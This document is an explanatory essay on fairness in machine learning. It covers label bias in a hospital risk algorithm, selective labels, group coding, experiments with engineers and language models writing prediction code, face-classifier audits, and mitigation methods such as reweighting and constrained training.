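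The software used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, to predict what each patient would cost the following year. It did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their predicted cost was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The scores were well calibrated on cost. At the median score, care later cost $5,147 for black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Blood pressure readings and laboratory tests for diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia showed the same pattern.

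The hospital system spent about $1,801 a year less on black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. It spent less on their surgery and specialist care, but more on their emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues looked to research in economics, medicine and psychology for other explanations. Poorer patients may struggle to get transport or time off work, some black patients distrust the medical system, and some doctors perceive black patients differently. In one trial, black patients accepted more preventive care when researchers randomly assigned them a black doctor. Because of the spending gap, a model that predicts cost accurately will understate black patients' need.

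A check of selection rates would not have revealed the problem. Black patients made up 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the threshold for automatic selection, so the software selected them at about 1.6 times the rate of white patients. Jacobs and Wallach describe the 18% figure as surprisingly low, but it is low only relative to how ill these patients were.

Obermeyer and colleagues used a simulation to estimate the size of the problem. They replaced white patients just above the threshold with sicker black patients below it until black and white patients at the threshold were equally healthy. The black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation relied on knowing how ill each patient was, which a real model would have to predict, so the 46.5% figure is not the result of a repaired model.

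To see what a different label could achieve, the researchers trained three new models in the same way, again without race, and tested them on patients the models had not seen. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each model:

| Label | Their share of all costs | Their share of all chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
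| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of black patients among those selected, without any fairness constraint. The model trained on chronic conditions also selected patients who accounted for more of the illness but less of the cost.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. At the same scores, black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. A new label that combined health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. Chicago Booth, the business school of one of the researchers, gives the reduction as 86%, which doesn't match the paper's counts.

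Optum called the researchers' conclusion "misleading" because hospitals also rely on other information and above all on doctors' expertise, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The enrolment data offer little support for this defence. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were black. Picking patients at random among those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, which the paper reports is not statistically different. Picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have given 26.9%.

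A better defence of the software is that hospitals may want to save money. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (2024) tested whether another algorithm could be both fairer and more accurate than the hospital's, and the conclusion changed when accuracy meant predicting cost instead of health. If the aim is to find the most expensive patients, the health gap results from that aim, not from a measurement error. Obermeyer and colleagues argue, however, that the programmes mainly prevent sudden deterioration and don't reduce every kind of cost, which suggests using avoidable cost or health as the label.

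### Did the new label make anyone healthier?

The 84% reduction was measured in records and doesn't show whether patients' health later improved. PBS reported in 2019 that Optum was working with the researchers on a fix. According to NYCLU, a civil liberties organisation in New York, state officials asked Optum's parent company, UnitedHealth Group, to show that the algorithm did not discriminate. No published evaluation seems to have followed patients chosen with the new label to see whether they fared better than those the old label would have chosen.

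The patients with the greatest need do not necessarily benefit most from care management. Hospitals assume that they do, and so use need as a stand-in for benefit. A very ill patient can gain little from another phone call from a nurse. Randomised trials of care management have found results ranging from large reductions in hospital use to no effect.

Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, tried predicting benefit directly. They studied 9,266 high-risk patients in Washington State on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. Some clinics kept ranking patients by their risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay, while others switched to ranking them by how much the care management programme was likely to reduce that risk. Only about a fifth of the patients in the top third of one ranking were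 also in the top third of the other. The new ranking favoured people with fewer illnesses but newer diagnoses and more trouble getting their medicines, so a model that counts chronic conditions might well have passed over many of them.

Clinics that switched ranking methods had 92 fewer emergency visits and hospital stays per 1,000 patient-months, about half the expected number. However, nobody assigned the clinics at random, and all but one of the authors work for the company that ran the programme. They calculate that an unmeasured variable could explain the result if it was associated with both the ranking method and the outcome by a factor of 1.5. They report no difference in effect by race, but a substantial difference is still possible. The estimated reduction was 65 for black patients, with a plausible range of 15 to 114, and 106 for white patients.

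### Comparing labels before training a model

Obermeyer and colleagues needed a large set of linked records to find the fault in the label. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) present AEquity, a method meant to find such faults with much less data. They tested it on 1,024 patients from the health care dataset, half black and half white, with the same three candidate labels.

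AEquity trains a small neural network to compress and reconstruct patients' records. The method measures how quickly the network's errors fall as it trains on more patients from a group, and uses this to estimate how many examples the network needs to learn what that group's records look like. If black and white patients whom a label marks as high-risk have similar records, the estimates for the two groups should be close.

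When high risk meant high total cost, the estimates differed by 0.47 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 1.4. When it meant many chronic conditions, the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The method therefore supports using chronic conditions as the label, as Obermeyer and colleagues do. Among low-risk patients, differences remained for all three labels, though they were smallest for chronic conditions.

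The result is encouraging, but the researchers knew beforehand which label was expected to be better. Similar records also do not prove that a label is valid. A label could measure need equally badly in both groups, and equally needy patients could have different illnesses. AEquity could serve as an easy first check, but someone would still have to examine what the label means.

A count of chronic conditions may well understate black patients' need too, because it includes only illnesses that doctors have diagnosed. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024) point out in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* that a model trained on diabetes diagnoses could underestimate the risk in groups with less access to care. They used a national health survey that included blood tests, which can reveal undiagnosed diabetes.

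### When more information makes predictions worse

Developers often have no better label than a biased one, but they can still choose the features. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that when the label is biased, the usual advice to include every feature that improves predictions can fail.

Imagine two areas with 1,000 residents each. In both, the same 200 people commit an offence every year. Police arrest 60% of offenders in the first area, which they patrol heavily, and 20% in the second. Consider only the residents whom police did not arrest last year:

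| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| Residents without an arrest | 880 | 960 |
| Offend next year | 80 (9%) | 160 (17%) |
| Arrested next year | 48 (5.5%) | 32 (3.3%) |

A clean record is better evidence of innocence where police watch closely. A model that uses only the arrest record predicts the same risk of arrest, 4.3%, for everyone in the table. Adding the area improves the model's predictions of arrest, but it then ranks residents of the heavily policed area as more dangerous, although they are less dangerous. Suppose a crime prevention programme has 440 places for people with clean records. If it chose people using the model that includes the area, they would all come from the heavily policed area, and the programme would reach about 40 offenders. Choosing at random from both areas would reach about 57.

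Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose a model predicts the average label for people with features X, and a developer adds a feature Z. The mean squared error on the construct then changes by

V − 2C

V is the average variance of the new predictions among people with the same X, and C is the average covariance between those predictions and the construct within the same groups. If the label equals the construct, or differs from it only by random noise, then C = V and the error falls by V. If the new predictions move in the opposite direction from the construct, C is negative and the error rises. In simple cases, a developer should leave out a feature if, given the remaining features, it is related to the label in one direction and to the construct in the other.

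Developers can calculate the relation to the label but usually not to the construct it stands for, because that requires evidence from outside the model's data. The paper cites a study that used mobile phone movements to estimate actual speeding, and found that police issued speeding tickets at different rates in different neighbourhoods even after accounting for those estimates.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also tested the idea on a synthetic version of the health care data released by Obermeyer and colleagues. They trained two models to predict cost, one on 150 features and the other on only the 128 about current health, leaving out past costs and demographics. At every programme size tested, the smaller model found more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and selected more black patients. Although earlier sections gave reasons to doubt that deleting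 a protected attribute makes a model fair, deleting features helped here because those features carried information about spending that was misleading about illness.

Modeling how a variable affects the training labels can work better than deleting the variable. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) considers models trained on diabetes diagnoses. Adding insurance status made a standard model worse at predicting diabetes itself, because people with poor access to care are less likely to be diagnosed. A model that accounted for this difference in diagnosis did better than standard models with or without insurance status. But this approach requires prior knowledge of how insurance affects diagnosis, which the diagnoses alone do not provide.

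### Outcomes that nobody observes

A label can also be missing, as with the *selective labels* described earlier. A court, for example, learns whether defendants commit an offence before trial only if it releases them. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, warn that accuracy on the observed cases can mislead where it matters most. If the people a court detained would not have reoffended, a tool that recommended detaining them was wrong, but the error does not appear in the data.

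The most cautious remedy is to calculate with every possible value of the missing outcomes. Suppose a court releases 70 of 100 defendants in group A, and 14 of them reoffend. The group's base rate is 14% if none of the other 30 would have reoffended and 44% if all of them would have. In group B, the court releases 90 of 100 and 18 reoffend, so the base rate is between 18% and 28%. We therefore cannot tell from the data which group has the higher base rate. Even so, Liu and colleagues show how one can sometimes construct an algorithm that makes fewer errors in both groups, without widening the gap in selection rates, whatever the missing outcomes would have been.

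Weighting gives a more precise answer but requires a stronger assumption. If the court releases a quarter of defendants with a certain record, each released defendant can count four times, to represent three others who were not released. This works only if judges' decisions depend on nothing relevant beyond the recorded facts. If judges also respond to how a defendant behaves in the courtroom, the people they release are not a fair sample of defendants with that record.

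The economists David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Peter Hull use differences between judges instead. Where courts assign cases almost at random, strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Suppose four judges release 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of a group, and 10%, 12%, 14% and 16% of those released, respectively, reoffend. Extending this trend to a judge who releases everyone gives an estimated base rate of 18%. Researchers can repeat this for each racial group, and separately for defendants whom an algorithm rates as high-risk and low-risk, to estimate the algorithm's error rates. The method allows for judges who notice things that are not in the records, but it relies on the trend continuing beyond the most lenient judge.

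All three remedies fill in missing labels but don't change what the labels mean. If the outcome is a new arrest, the corrected figures still describe arrests.

### Who counts as a member of which group

Fairness metrics also require measuring the groups themselves. Jacobs and Wallach point out that race and gender are contested constructs whose meaning varies between cultures and over time. They prefer to have people describe themselves, and warn that inferring these characteristics from other data is likely to cause harm.

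Researchers need a rule for coding race even when patients report it themselves. Obermeyer and colleagues counted patients as black if they identified as black, even if they also identified as something else, and as white only if they reported no other race or ethnicity. This gave them a clear comparison, but they could not study people who belong to several groups.

An invented example shows how much such a rule can matter. Suppose a model looks for seriously ill patients and misses some of them:

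| How patients describe themselves | Seriously ill | Missed by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Black only | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Black and white | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| White only | 400 | 80 (20%) |

If the hospital counts the middle group as black, the model misses 30% of ill black patients and 20% of ill white patients, a gap of 10 points. If it counts them as white or as a separate group, the gap between black and white patients is 20 points. The model makes the same decisions in each case, so a hospital that changed its coding rule between two audits could report that it had halved the disparity when nothing had changed for patients.

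Broad categories can hide differences in the same way. For example, DWP's model flags non-UK nationals at a high rate on average, but the disparity could be much larger for some nationalities and absent for others.

When organisations lack people's own reports of their race or ethnicity, they sometimes estimate the probability that a person belongs to each group. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) examines how errors in these estimates affect an audit of a score for osteoporosis risk among women on Medicare, the American public insurance for older people. If the estimated share of each group had a relative error of 20%, the ranges of possible results overlapped for all four racial and ethnic groups, so the audit could no longer reliably show which group the score served worst.

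The right way to code race depends partly on why a disparity arises. If doctors offer less treatment to patients they see as black, the relevant fact is how others classify a patient. If patients avoid hospitals because of their community's past experience with medicine, how they identify themselves is probably more relevant. Obermeyer and colleagues considered both explanations for the gap in spending, but their data recorded only how patients described themselves.

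## Do better data or better-informed engineers reduce bias?

A hospital that has chosen a better label still needs patient records to train the model and engineers to build it. Critics of biased systems often blame either data that misrepresent some groups or programmers, mostly men, who pass their own prejudices on to their code. A company can address the first problem by buying new data and the second by hiring and training different people. Researchers have compared these remedies in a randomized experiment.

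### An experiment with 400 engineers

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, gave about 400 machine learning engineers the same job, which was to predict people's mathematics scores from biographical facts of the kind found on a job application. Most were taking a machine learning course at a university, where the task was graded homework. The others were freelancers with more experience. Each engineer built a model and applied it to 20,000 people whose real scores on an international test of adult skills were known to the researchers. A computer assigned the engineers at random to four groups:

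| Training data | Help |
|---|---|
| Selected | None |
| Representative | None |
| Selected | A reminder that algorithms can be biased |
| Selected | The reminder and a short, jargon-free guide to correcting for selection |

The selected data imitated the kind of data companies often use because it is easy to get. The experiment's registered plan, *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2019), describes a sample of people who fit the stereotypes about who is good at mathematics.

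An invented example shows what such a sample does to a model. Suppose half of all men and half of all women score 300 and everyone else scores 200, so both sexes average 250. From 100 men and 100 women, a company gets data on all 50 high-scoring men but only 25 low-scoring men, and on all 50 low-scoring women but only 25 high-scoring women. In these data men average 267 and women 233, so a model that uses sex learns a gap of 33 points that does not exist. Comparing the number of men and women would not reveal the problem, because the data contain 75 of each. Collecting ten times as many people in the same way would not help either. The company needs a *representative sample*, in which each kind of person appears in the same proportion as in the population, or it has to know how the selection worked and correct for it.

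The researchers looked for bias by comparing the predictions with the real scores and by having the models score pairs of candidates who were identical except for their sex. The second check is the simple version of counterfactual fairness that many participants in the credit-rating study preferred. Neither check involves a threshold, so the experiment does not show what selection rates or error rates would have been if an employer had used the predictions to hire.

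### What changed the predictions

Most of the bias came from the data. Engineers who received representative data built less biased models, and about a third of this benefit came from extra effort. They spent more hours on the task, and they responded more strongly when the researchers offered more credit for accuracy or raised the standard for passing. Cowgill and colleagues think that an extra hour of work improves a model more when the data are good. A company that buys better data but gives its engineers no time to use it might lose part of the benefit.

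The reminder made predictions more accurate, but mainly by reducing their variance. The average squared error is the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors. Suppose a model's predictions for two women are 30 points too low and 10 points too high. The average error is −10 and the average squared error is 500. If a more careful engineer gets errors of −15 and −5, the average squared error falls to 125, but the model still underestimates women by 10 points on average. Judging the reminder by accuracy alone would therefore make it seem much more effective against bias than it was.

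Engineers who understood the technical guide did reduce bias. Most did not understand it, and their models were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. The researchers randomly assigned who received the guide but not who understood it, so the engineers who understood it may have been better programmers anyway. A company that hands out such a guide can expect the overall result for everyone who received it, which is less encouraging.

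The finding that bias is "mostly caused by the data" also depends partly on the experiment's design. Cowgill and colleagues chose how distorted the selected data would be, and a milder selection would have left less bias for better data to remove. They also gave every engineer a good label, the result of a professionally designed test. The experiment is strong evidence that engineers do not repair a badly selected sample by themselves, but weak evidence about how much of the bias in deployed systems comes from sampling.

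The four-page summary published in 2020 gives no sizes for these effects apart from the one-third share. Cowgill's CV still listed the experiment only as a conference paper in May 2026 (Cowgill 2026), and nobody seems to have repeated it.

### Does it matter who writes the code?

Cowgill and colleagues also found no evidence that women, members of minorities, or engineers who scored low on an implicit association test wrote less biased code. The test measures how readily a person associates men with careers. Only about 5% of the engineers were black or Latino, or roughly 20 people spread over four groups, so the study could have missed even a large difference for them.

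The engineers' errors were correlated within demographic groups, however, and especially among men. Two men tended to overestimate and underestimate the same people. This matters if a company averages two models. When both models have errors with variance σ² and the correlation between the errors is ρ, the variance of the averaged error is

σ² × (1 + ρ)/2

Averaging two models removes more of the variance in their errors when those errors are less correlated. For example, it removes 10% at a correlation of 0.8 and 25% at 0.5 (both correlations are invented). Cowgill and colleagues found that averaging a man's model with a woman's improved performance for this reason. But if both models underestimate women by 10 points, so does their average. The greater accuracy of mixed teams therefore doesn't imply a smaller disparity. The teams were also hypothetical, since each engineer worked alone and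 the researchers combined the models afterwards.

*Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems* (2021) argues that the experiment does not prove diversity is useless. The researchers had already fixed what to predict, how to measure success and which features to use, and they disguised the features' names. An engineer who knew from experience that some fact about women's careers is misleading could not have recognised it in the data. Nobody could argue with a colleague or ask whether a mathematics test was the right basis for hiring. The paper acknowledges that many real engineers work under similar restrictions, so the finding may still hold for them. People with different backgrounds could matter more at an earlier stage, for instance when a hospital decides to predict costs. This is plausible, but the paper calls for more studies of diverse teams.

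One experiment has since looked at that earlier stage. Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, asked 27 pairs of software engineering students to set priorities for a bank's planned system for assessing loan applicants. Each pair rated 24 proposed features from 1 (do not implement) to 4 (high priority). Reviewers had classified eight of them as good for fairness, eight as risky and eight as neutral. One proposal, for example, was to flag applicants from low-income neighbourhoods for additional scrutiny. In 13 pairs at least one student identified as LGBTQIA+:

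| Average per pair | LGBTQ-diverse pairs | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Risky features rejected (of 8) | 5.23 | 4.29 |
| Fairness features given top priority (of 8) | 1.69 | 2.21 |
| Total (of 16) | 6.92 | 6.50 |

The paper's title claims more than these figures support. The mixed pairs rejected more risky features but gave top priority to fewer features that promote fairness, and the totals differ by less than half a feature. The researchers did not calculate whether differences of this size could easily arise by chance among 27 pairs. They had also asked about gender, race, disability and other characteristics, and chose sexual orientation afterwards because it divided the pairs into groups of similar size. No one built the system, so the researchers could not measure any disparity in its results.

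None of this counts against hiring a more diverse workforce, which has other justifications. *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems* warns against justifying it by better performance, because the benefits tend to appear in teams that already treat their members as equals. An employer who adds one person from a minority to a hostile team probably won't get fairer software.

### When a language model writes the code

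Language models now write much of the code that engineers used to write, so it matters whether reminders work on them. In *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to write programs that train a predictor for tasks such as creditworthiness, reoffending and passing the bar exam. The prompt listed the available features and told the model to use only useful ones. The models included protected attributes such as race, sex and age in the predictor about 88% of the time. The models selected among the features. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, included 89% of the protected attributes but only 11% of the irrelevant ones, such as a person's favourite colour.

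The researchers then tried instructions of increasing precision. The table shows how often protected attributes still appeared in the programs of four of the models:

| | No instruction | Avoid biased code | Do not use sensitive attributes | Do not use race, sex, age and so on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 79% | 74% | 38% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 86% | 57% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71% | 83% | 59% | 9% |
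| CodeGemma 7B | 99% | 97% | 91% | 76% |

Asking the models in general terms to avoid bias had almost no effect, and Gemma used protected attributes more often afterwards. Naming the attributes worked well for the three larger models. The models could recognise the use of protected attributes when the researchers showed them finished code, so ignorance was not the obstacle. Much as with human engineers, a vague warning changed little and precise guidance helped only those able to follow it. All ten models are from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may behave differently.

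Bui and colleagues count the use of a protected attribute as bias, but they did not train the predictors or measure any disparity. Deleting the attribute can leave a disparity intact, as the Dutch student grants rule showed, and including race made prices fairer in the car insurance example. In the 180 programs that the researchers read closely, the language models had added protected attributes only as features that might improve accuracy, never to correct for anything. A developer who wants an attribute in the data for an audit but not in the predictor therefore has to say so.

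### Collecting faces

Software that analyses faces provides the best-known case of a disparity that shrank after outsiders had measured it. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company behind Face++ that classify a face as male or female. The usual test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, so the two computer scientists put together photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in 2018, after the companies had released new versions, and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The table gives the share of women whom each product classified as men:

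| | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Lighter-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Lighter-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.7% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 6.0% | 4.1% | 1.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 7.1% | 17.0% | 2.4% |

If Y = 1 means the person is a woman, this tests equal opportunity between skin tones. The gap fell from 19 percentage points to about 1 at Microsoft, from 28.5 to about 3 at Face++ and from about 28 to 15 at IBM. Products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women in 2018. The comparison suggests that being named publicly put pressure on the first three companies, although companies were not randomly assigned to the audit.

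It is less clear how much of the improvement came from better data. Microsoft said it had expanded its training data and collected new images with attention to skin tone, sex and age, but it also said it had improved the classifier. The second audit used the same photographs as the first, and by then the companies knew what kinds of faces the test set contained. The photographs were official portraits, which are easier to classify than pictures from a security camera. The disparity clearly fell on this test set, but the audit did not measure errors in use and could not establish whether anyone benefits from software that guesses people's sex. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw this function.

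Buolamwini and Gebru sorted the faces with the Fitzpatrick scale, which a dermatologist developed to describe how skin reacts to sunlight. It has only six types and was first designed for white patients. The sociologist Ellis Monk, who studies how skin tone affects people's lives within and between racial groups, developed a ten-tone scale that Google published in 2022. A finer scale can reveal a disparity that a broad category of "darker" skin hides. However, *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023), a study from Google, found that annotators in different regions systematically placed the same faces differently on Monk's scale. It recommended using several annotators from different regions for each image. The scale improves the measurement of groups, but developers still have to act on the measurements to reduce errors.

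In 2025 Sony published the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, a collection of 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. Earlier collections mostly took photographs from the internet without asking the people in them. The people in Sony's collection consented, were paid and can withdraw their images. They also described their own age, ancestry and pronouns, so nobody had to guess these from their faces. Tests with the benchmark traced some models' lower accuracy for people who use "she/her" to the greater variety of their hairstyles, which gives developers a specific problem to work on. But the collection is meant for evaluating models, and its publication did not show that disparities had fallen in any product.

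### Why a balanced sample cannot repair a biased label

Adding pictures of darker-skinned women can help a face classifier because most of the new pictures are labeled correctly, but more data did not help the engineer whose ratings of female job candidates all came from the same biased raters.

In the earlier example, officials who distrust foreign documents refuse every undue claim in group B and 12.5% of the proper ones. The share of refusals in that group is

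P(refused) = P(refused | undue) × P(undue) + P(refused | proper) × P(proper)

or 1 × 0.2 + 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.3. If the agency collects ten times as many records from group B, it gets ten times as many refusals, and a third of them are still mistakes. The larger sample makes the estimate of 30% more precise, and the model learns more reliably that foreign documents predict a refusal. Sampling determines how many records of each kind the model sees. It does not change P(refused | proper), which depends on how the officials behave.

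The agency could also balance the outcomes so that refusals make up 20% of the records in both groups. Group B's 400 records contain 120 refusals and 280 approvals, so the agency would have to discard 50 refusals at random to leave 70 among 350 records. The refusal rates in the training data would then match the true base rates, but about 23 of the remaining 70 refusals would still be of people with proper claims, and about 33 of the discarded refusals would have been correct. Someone would have to review the files again to identify the mistaken refusals.

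This is also why the result of the engineers' experiment does not apply to the hospital software that predicted costs. Even a perfectly representative sample of American patients would have contained the same gap in spending between equally ill black and white patients.

### Telling annotators about dialect

Companies that filter offensive messages train their software on examples that people have labelled, and outside expertise can change those labels. Linguists have described the grammar and vocabulary of African American English in detail, and some words that are insults elsewhere are harmless between speakers of this dialect. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Maarten Sap and colleagues found that a classifier trained on one widely used dataset labelled almost half of the inoffensive tweets in the dialect as offensive. The rate was far lower for tweets in English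 typical of white Americans. This is a disparity in false positive rates, one of the two error rates that equalized odds compares. Measuring it correctly depends on the original annotators having been right about which tweets were inoffensive. If they wrongly labelled inoffensive tweets in the dialect as offensive, the true disparity was larger.

The researchers then asked crowd workers to rate tweets in African American English. One group saw only the text, a second was also told that the tweet was probably in this dialect, and a third was asked to think about the author's likely race. The second and third groups were significantly less likely than the first to call a tweet offensive. Since the tweets were the same, the difference must have come from what the workers knew or believed about who wrote them.

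Labelling fewer tweets "offensive" does not necessarily make the labels more accurate. Some annotators may have realised that a word was harmless in context, while others may have hesitated to criticise a black author for a tweet that was abusive, perhaps towards another black person. Asking people who speak the dialect would help tell these cases apart. *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems* suggests matching annotators to dialects they know, for example in Spanish, where the same word can be an insult in one country and harmless in another. It adds that people often targeted by hate speech may notice slurs that the majority overlooks, so the best choice of annotators depends on whether the main worry is false positives or false negatives.

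Sap and colleagues changed the labels in their experiment but did not train a new filter on them. Their method is therefore a promising way to reduce label bias, though there is no figure for how much it would narrow the gap in false positive rates. To measure this, a company could train two filters on the same messages, one with each set of labels, and have speakers of the dialect judge a random sample of the messages each filter removes.

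### Recording who is in a dataset

Engineers often work with data that someone else collected, and cannot tell how it was sampled or what the labels mean. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) proposed that every dataset come with a document explaining this. As the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) summarises it, the creators answer questions about why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled the data, what uses it suits, and how they will distribute and maintain it. A datasheet for the benefit records would have to state that the label marks an official's refusal, and that nobody checked most of the low-scoring claims. *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems* would add a description of the labellers' backgrounds.

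Medicine has more specific advice. STANDING Together, an international project, published 29 recommendations in 2024 after consulting more than 350 people from 58 countries, including patients. The project asks creators of health datasets to report which groups the data include, which are missing and why, and how they determined characteristics such as ethnicity. In a second set of recommendations, it asks developers to check whether a dataset suits the intended patients and to report how their system performs for different groups. Such reporting would expose a coding rule that hides part of a gap, as in the earlier example of patients who identify as both black and white.

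Documentation can make a model fairer only if somebody acts on it, for instance by collecting more data or by not using the model for certain patients. No study seems to have shown that disparities fell because a hospital or company followed the recommendations. Documentation does help readers judge how far to trust a claim of equal performance. If a developer reports that a model finds 80% of serious illness in every group, but the dataset's documentation shows only 40 seriously ill patients from one group, the true figure for that group could plausibly be from about 65% to 90%.

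## Do mitigation algorithms meet the definition they are given?

Engineers who have a label, a dataset and a fairness definition can use a mitigation method before, during or after training to bring a model closer to that definition. In tests on stored data, most of these methods narrow the gap they target. They differ in how much of the gap remains and in how they affect everything the definition does not cover.

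### Reweighting the training data

Reweighting makes some training records count more than others. Kamiran and Calders presented it as a way to remove discrimination from data without changing any labels, and Amsterdam later used it on a model for welfare applications. The documentation of Holistic AI, a software library, gives the formula. A record's weight is the share of such records one would expect if group and label were unrelated, divided by their actual share:

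w(a, y) = P(a) × P(y) / P(a, y)

In the welfare agency's example, the money is not due in 50 of 100 applications from group A and 20 of 100 from group B, or 35% overall. An undue claim in group A therefore gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.35 / 0.25 = 0.7.

| | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, money not due | 50 | 0.7 | 35 |
| Group A, money due | 50 | 1.3 | 65 |
| Group B, money not due | 20 | 1.75 | 35 |
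| Group B, money due | 80 | 0.8125 | 65 |

After weighting, 35% of the claims in each group are undue, so the model no longer learns that group A is riskier in itself. But the weights do not change who applies. Suppose that in both groups, 80% of undue claims and 20% of proper ones come from people with irregular incomes, and that the agency flags everyone with an estimated risk above 60%. Without weights, a model that uses group and income estimates the risk for people with irregular incomes at 80% in group A and 50% in group B, so it flags 50 people in A and nobody in B. With weights, it estimates their risk at 68% in both groups and flags 50 people in A and 32 in B.

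The gap in flag rates has shrunk from 50 points to 18. In the weighted data the gap is zero, because the flags cover 41% of each group. It remains among real applicants, who are not weighted, because irregular incomes are more common in group A. The flags now happen to satisfy equalized odds, although the weights were meant to achieve statistical parity.

In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) tested reweighting on real data about income, reoffending, the bar exam and occupations. The resulting models were accurate for their level of disparity, but the disparity was often still substantial.

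### Training under a constraint

Agarwal and colleagues proposed a method of their own, called *exponentiated gradient*, which makes the fairness definition a condition of training. For statistical parity, the developer chooses a tolerance c, and each group's flag rate must lie within c of the overall flag rate. The method then looks for the model with the fewest errors that meets this condition. It does so by minimising

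L = error + Σ λₖ × (gₖ − c)

where each gₖ is the amount by which one group's flag rate is above or below the overall rate, and λₖ is the penalty on that departure.

The calculation works like a game between a learner and an auditor. In each round, the learner trains an ordinary model to minimise errors plus the current penalties. The auditor then checks the gaps and raises the penalty on any that exceed the tolerance. Each penalty is proportional to the exponential of the accumulated excess, so the penalty on a persistent gap grows quickly. The game stops when neither player could gain much by choosing differently.

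The penalties change the loss from flagging someone. Suppose a wrong decision has a loss of 1, and the penalties currently add 0.2 to the loss from flagging anyone in group A and subtract 0.2 in group B. For a person in group A with risk p, flagging has an expected loss of (1 − p) + 0.2 and not flagging has an expected loss of p, so flagging has the lower expected loss only if p is above 0.6. In group B, the same calculation gives 0.4. If the model can use the group as a feature, the penalties therefore set a separate threshold for each group. If it can't, it has to reduce the gap by changing how it uses features such as irregular income. The method needs to know people's groups during training but not when it makes decisions.

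The result is a random mixture of the models from all the rounds. For example, one model might flag group A 10 percentage points more often than group B, and another might flag it 5 points less often. If the agency uses the first model for a randomly chosen third of applicants and the second for the rest, the average gap is zero.

Agarwal and colleagues proved that the mixture comes close to the most accurate one that meets the condition, up to sampling error. For equalized odds, this error depends on how many people in a group have each outcome. If the agency has 20 undue claims from group B and the model flags 16 of them, the true rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on mitigation methods, warns that in a simpler variant, which tries out a grid of penalties, two groups can differ by up to twice the chosen bound. With a bound of five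 points, one group can be five points above the average and the other five points below it.

This kind of training can handle statistical parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, but not predictive parity or calibration. The last two are measured among the people who receive a given decision or score, and that set of people changes whenever the model changes.

The original method also allows only two decisions. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco, 2026) extends it to several, such as paying a claim, asking for documents or sending an inspector. Statistical parity then requires each decision to be equally common in every group, so nobody has to say which one is favourable. In each round, the learner calculates a weight for every possible decision about every record, combining the loss from an error with the current penalties.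 It then uses the highest-weighted decision as each record's temporary label and trains on these labels.

Tests of the extension covered seven datasets with three to six classes and used three measures of disparity. In about 90% of the comparisons, at least one version was no worse than an ordinary model on both fairness and predictive quality, and better on one of them. Predictive quality fell somewhat on the two datasets with the most classes.

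### Adjusting the decisions afterwards

The third approach doesn't change the trained model, only how the agency uses the model's scores. For equal opportunity, Hardt and colleagues set a separate threshold for each group so that the true positive rates match. Equalized odds is harder because the false positive rates must match as well, and there may be no pair of thresholds that makes both rates match.

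Suppose the model works better for group B (the figures are invented):

| | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, threshold 0.5 | 70% | 20% |
| Group B, threshold 0.7 | 60% | 10% |
| Group B, threshold 0.5 | 78% | 20% |
| Group B, threshold 0.3 | 90% | 40% |

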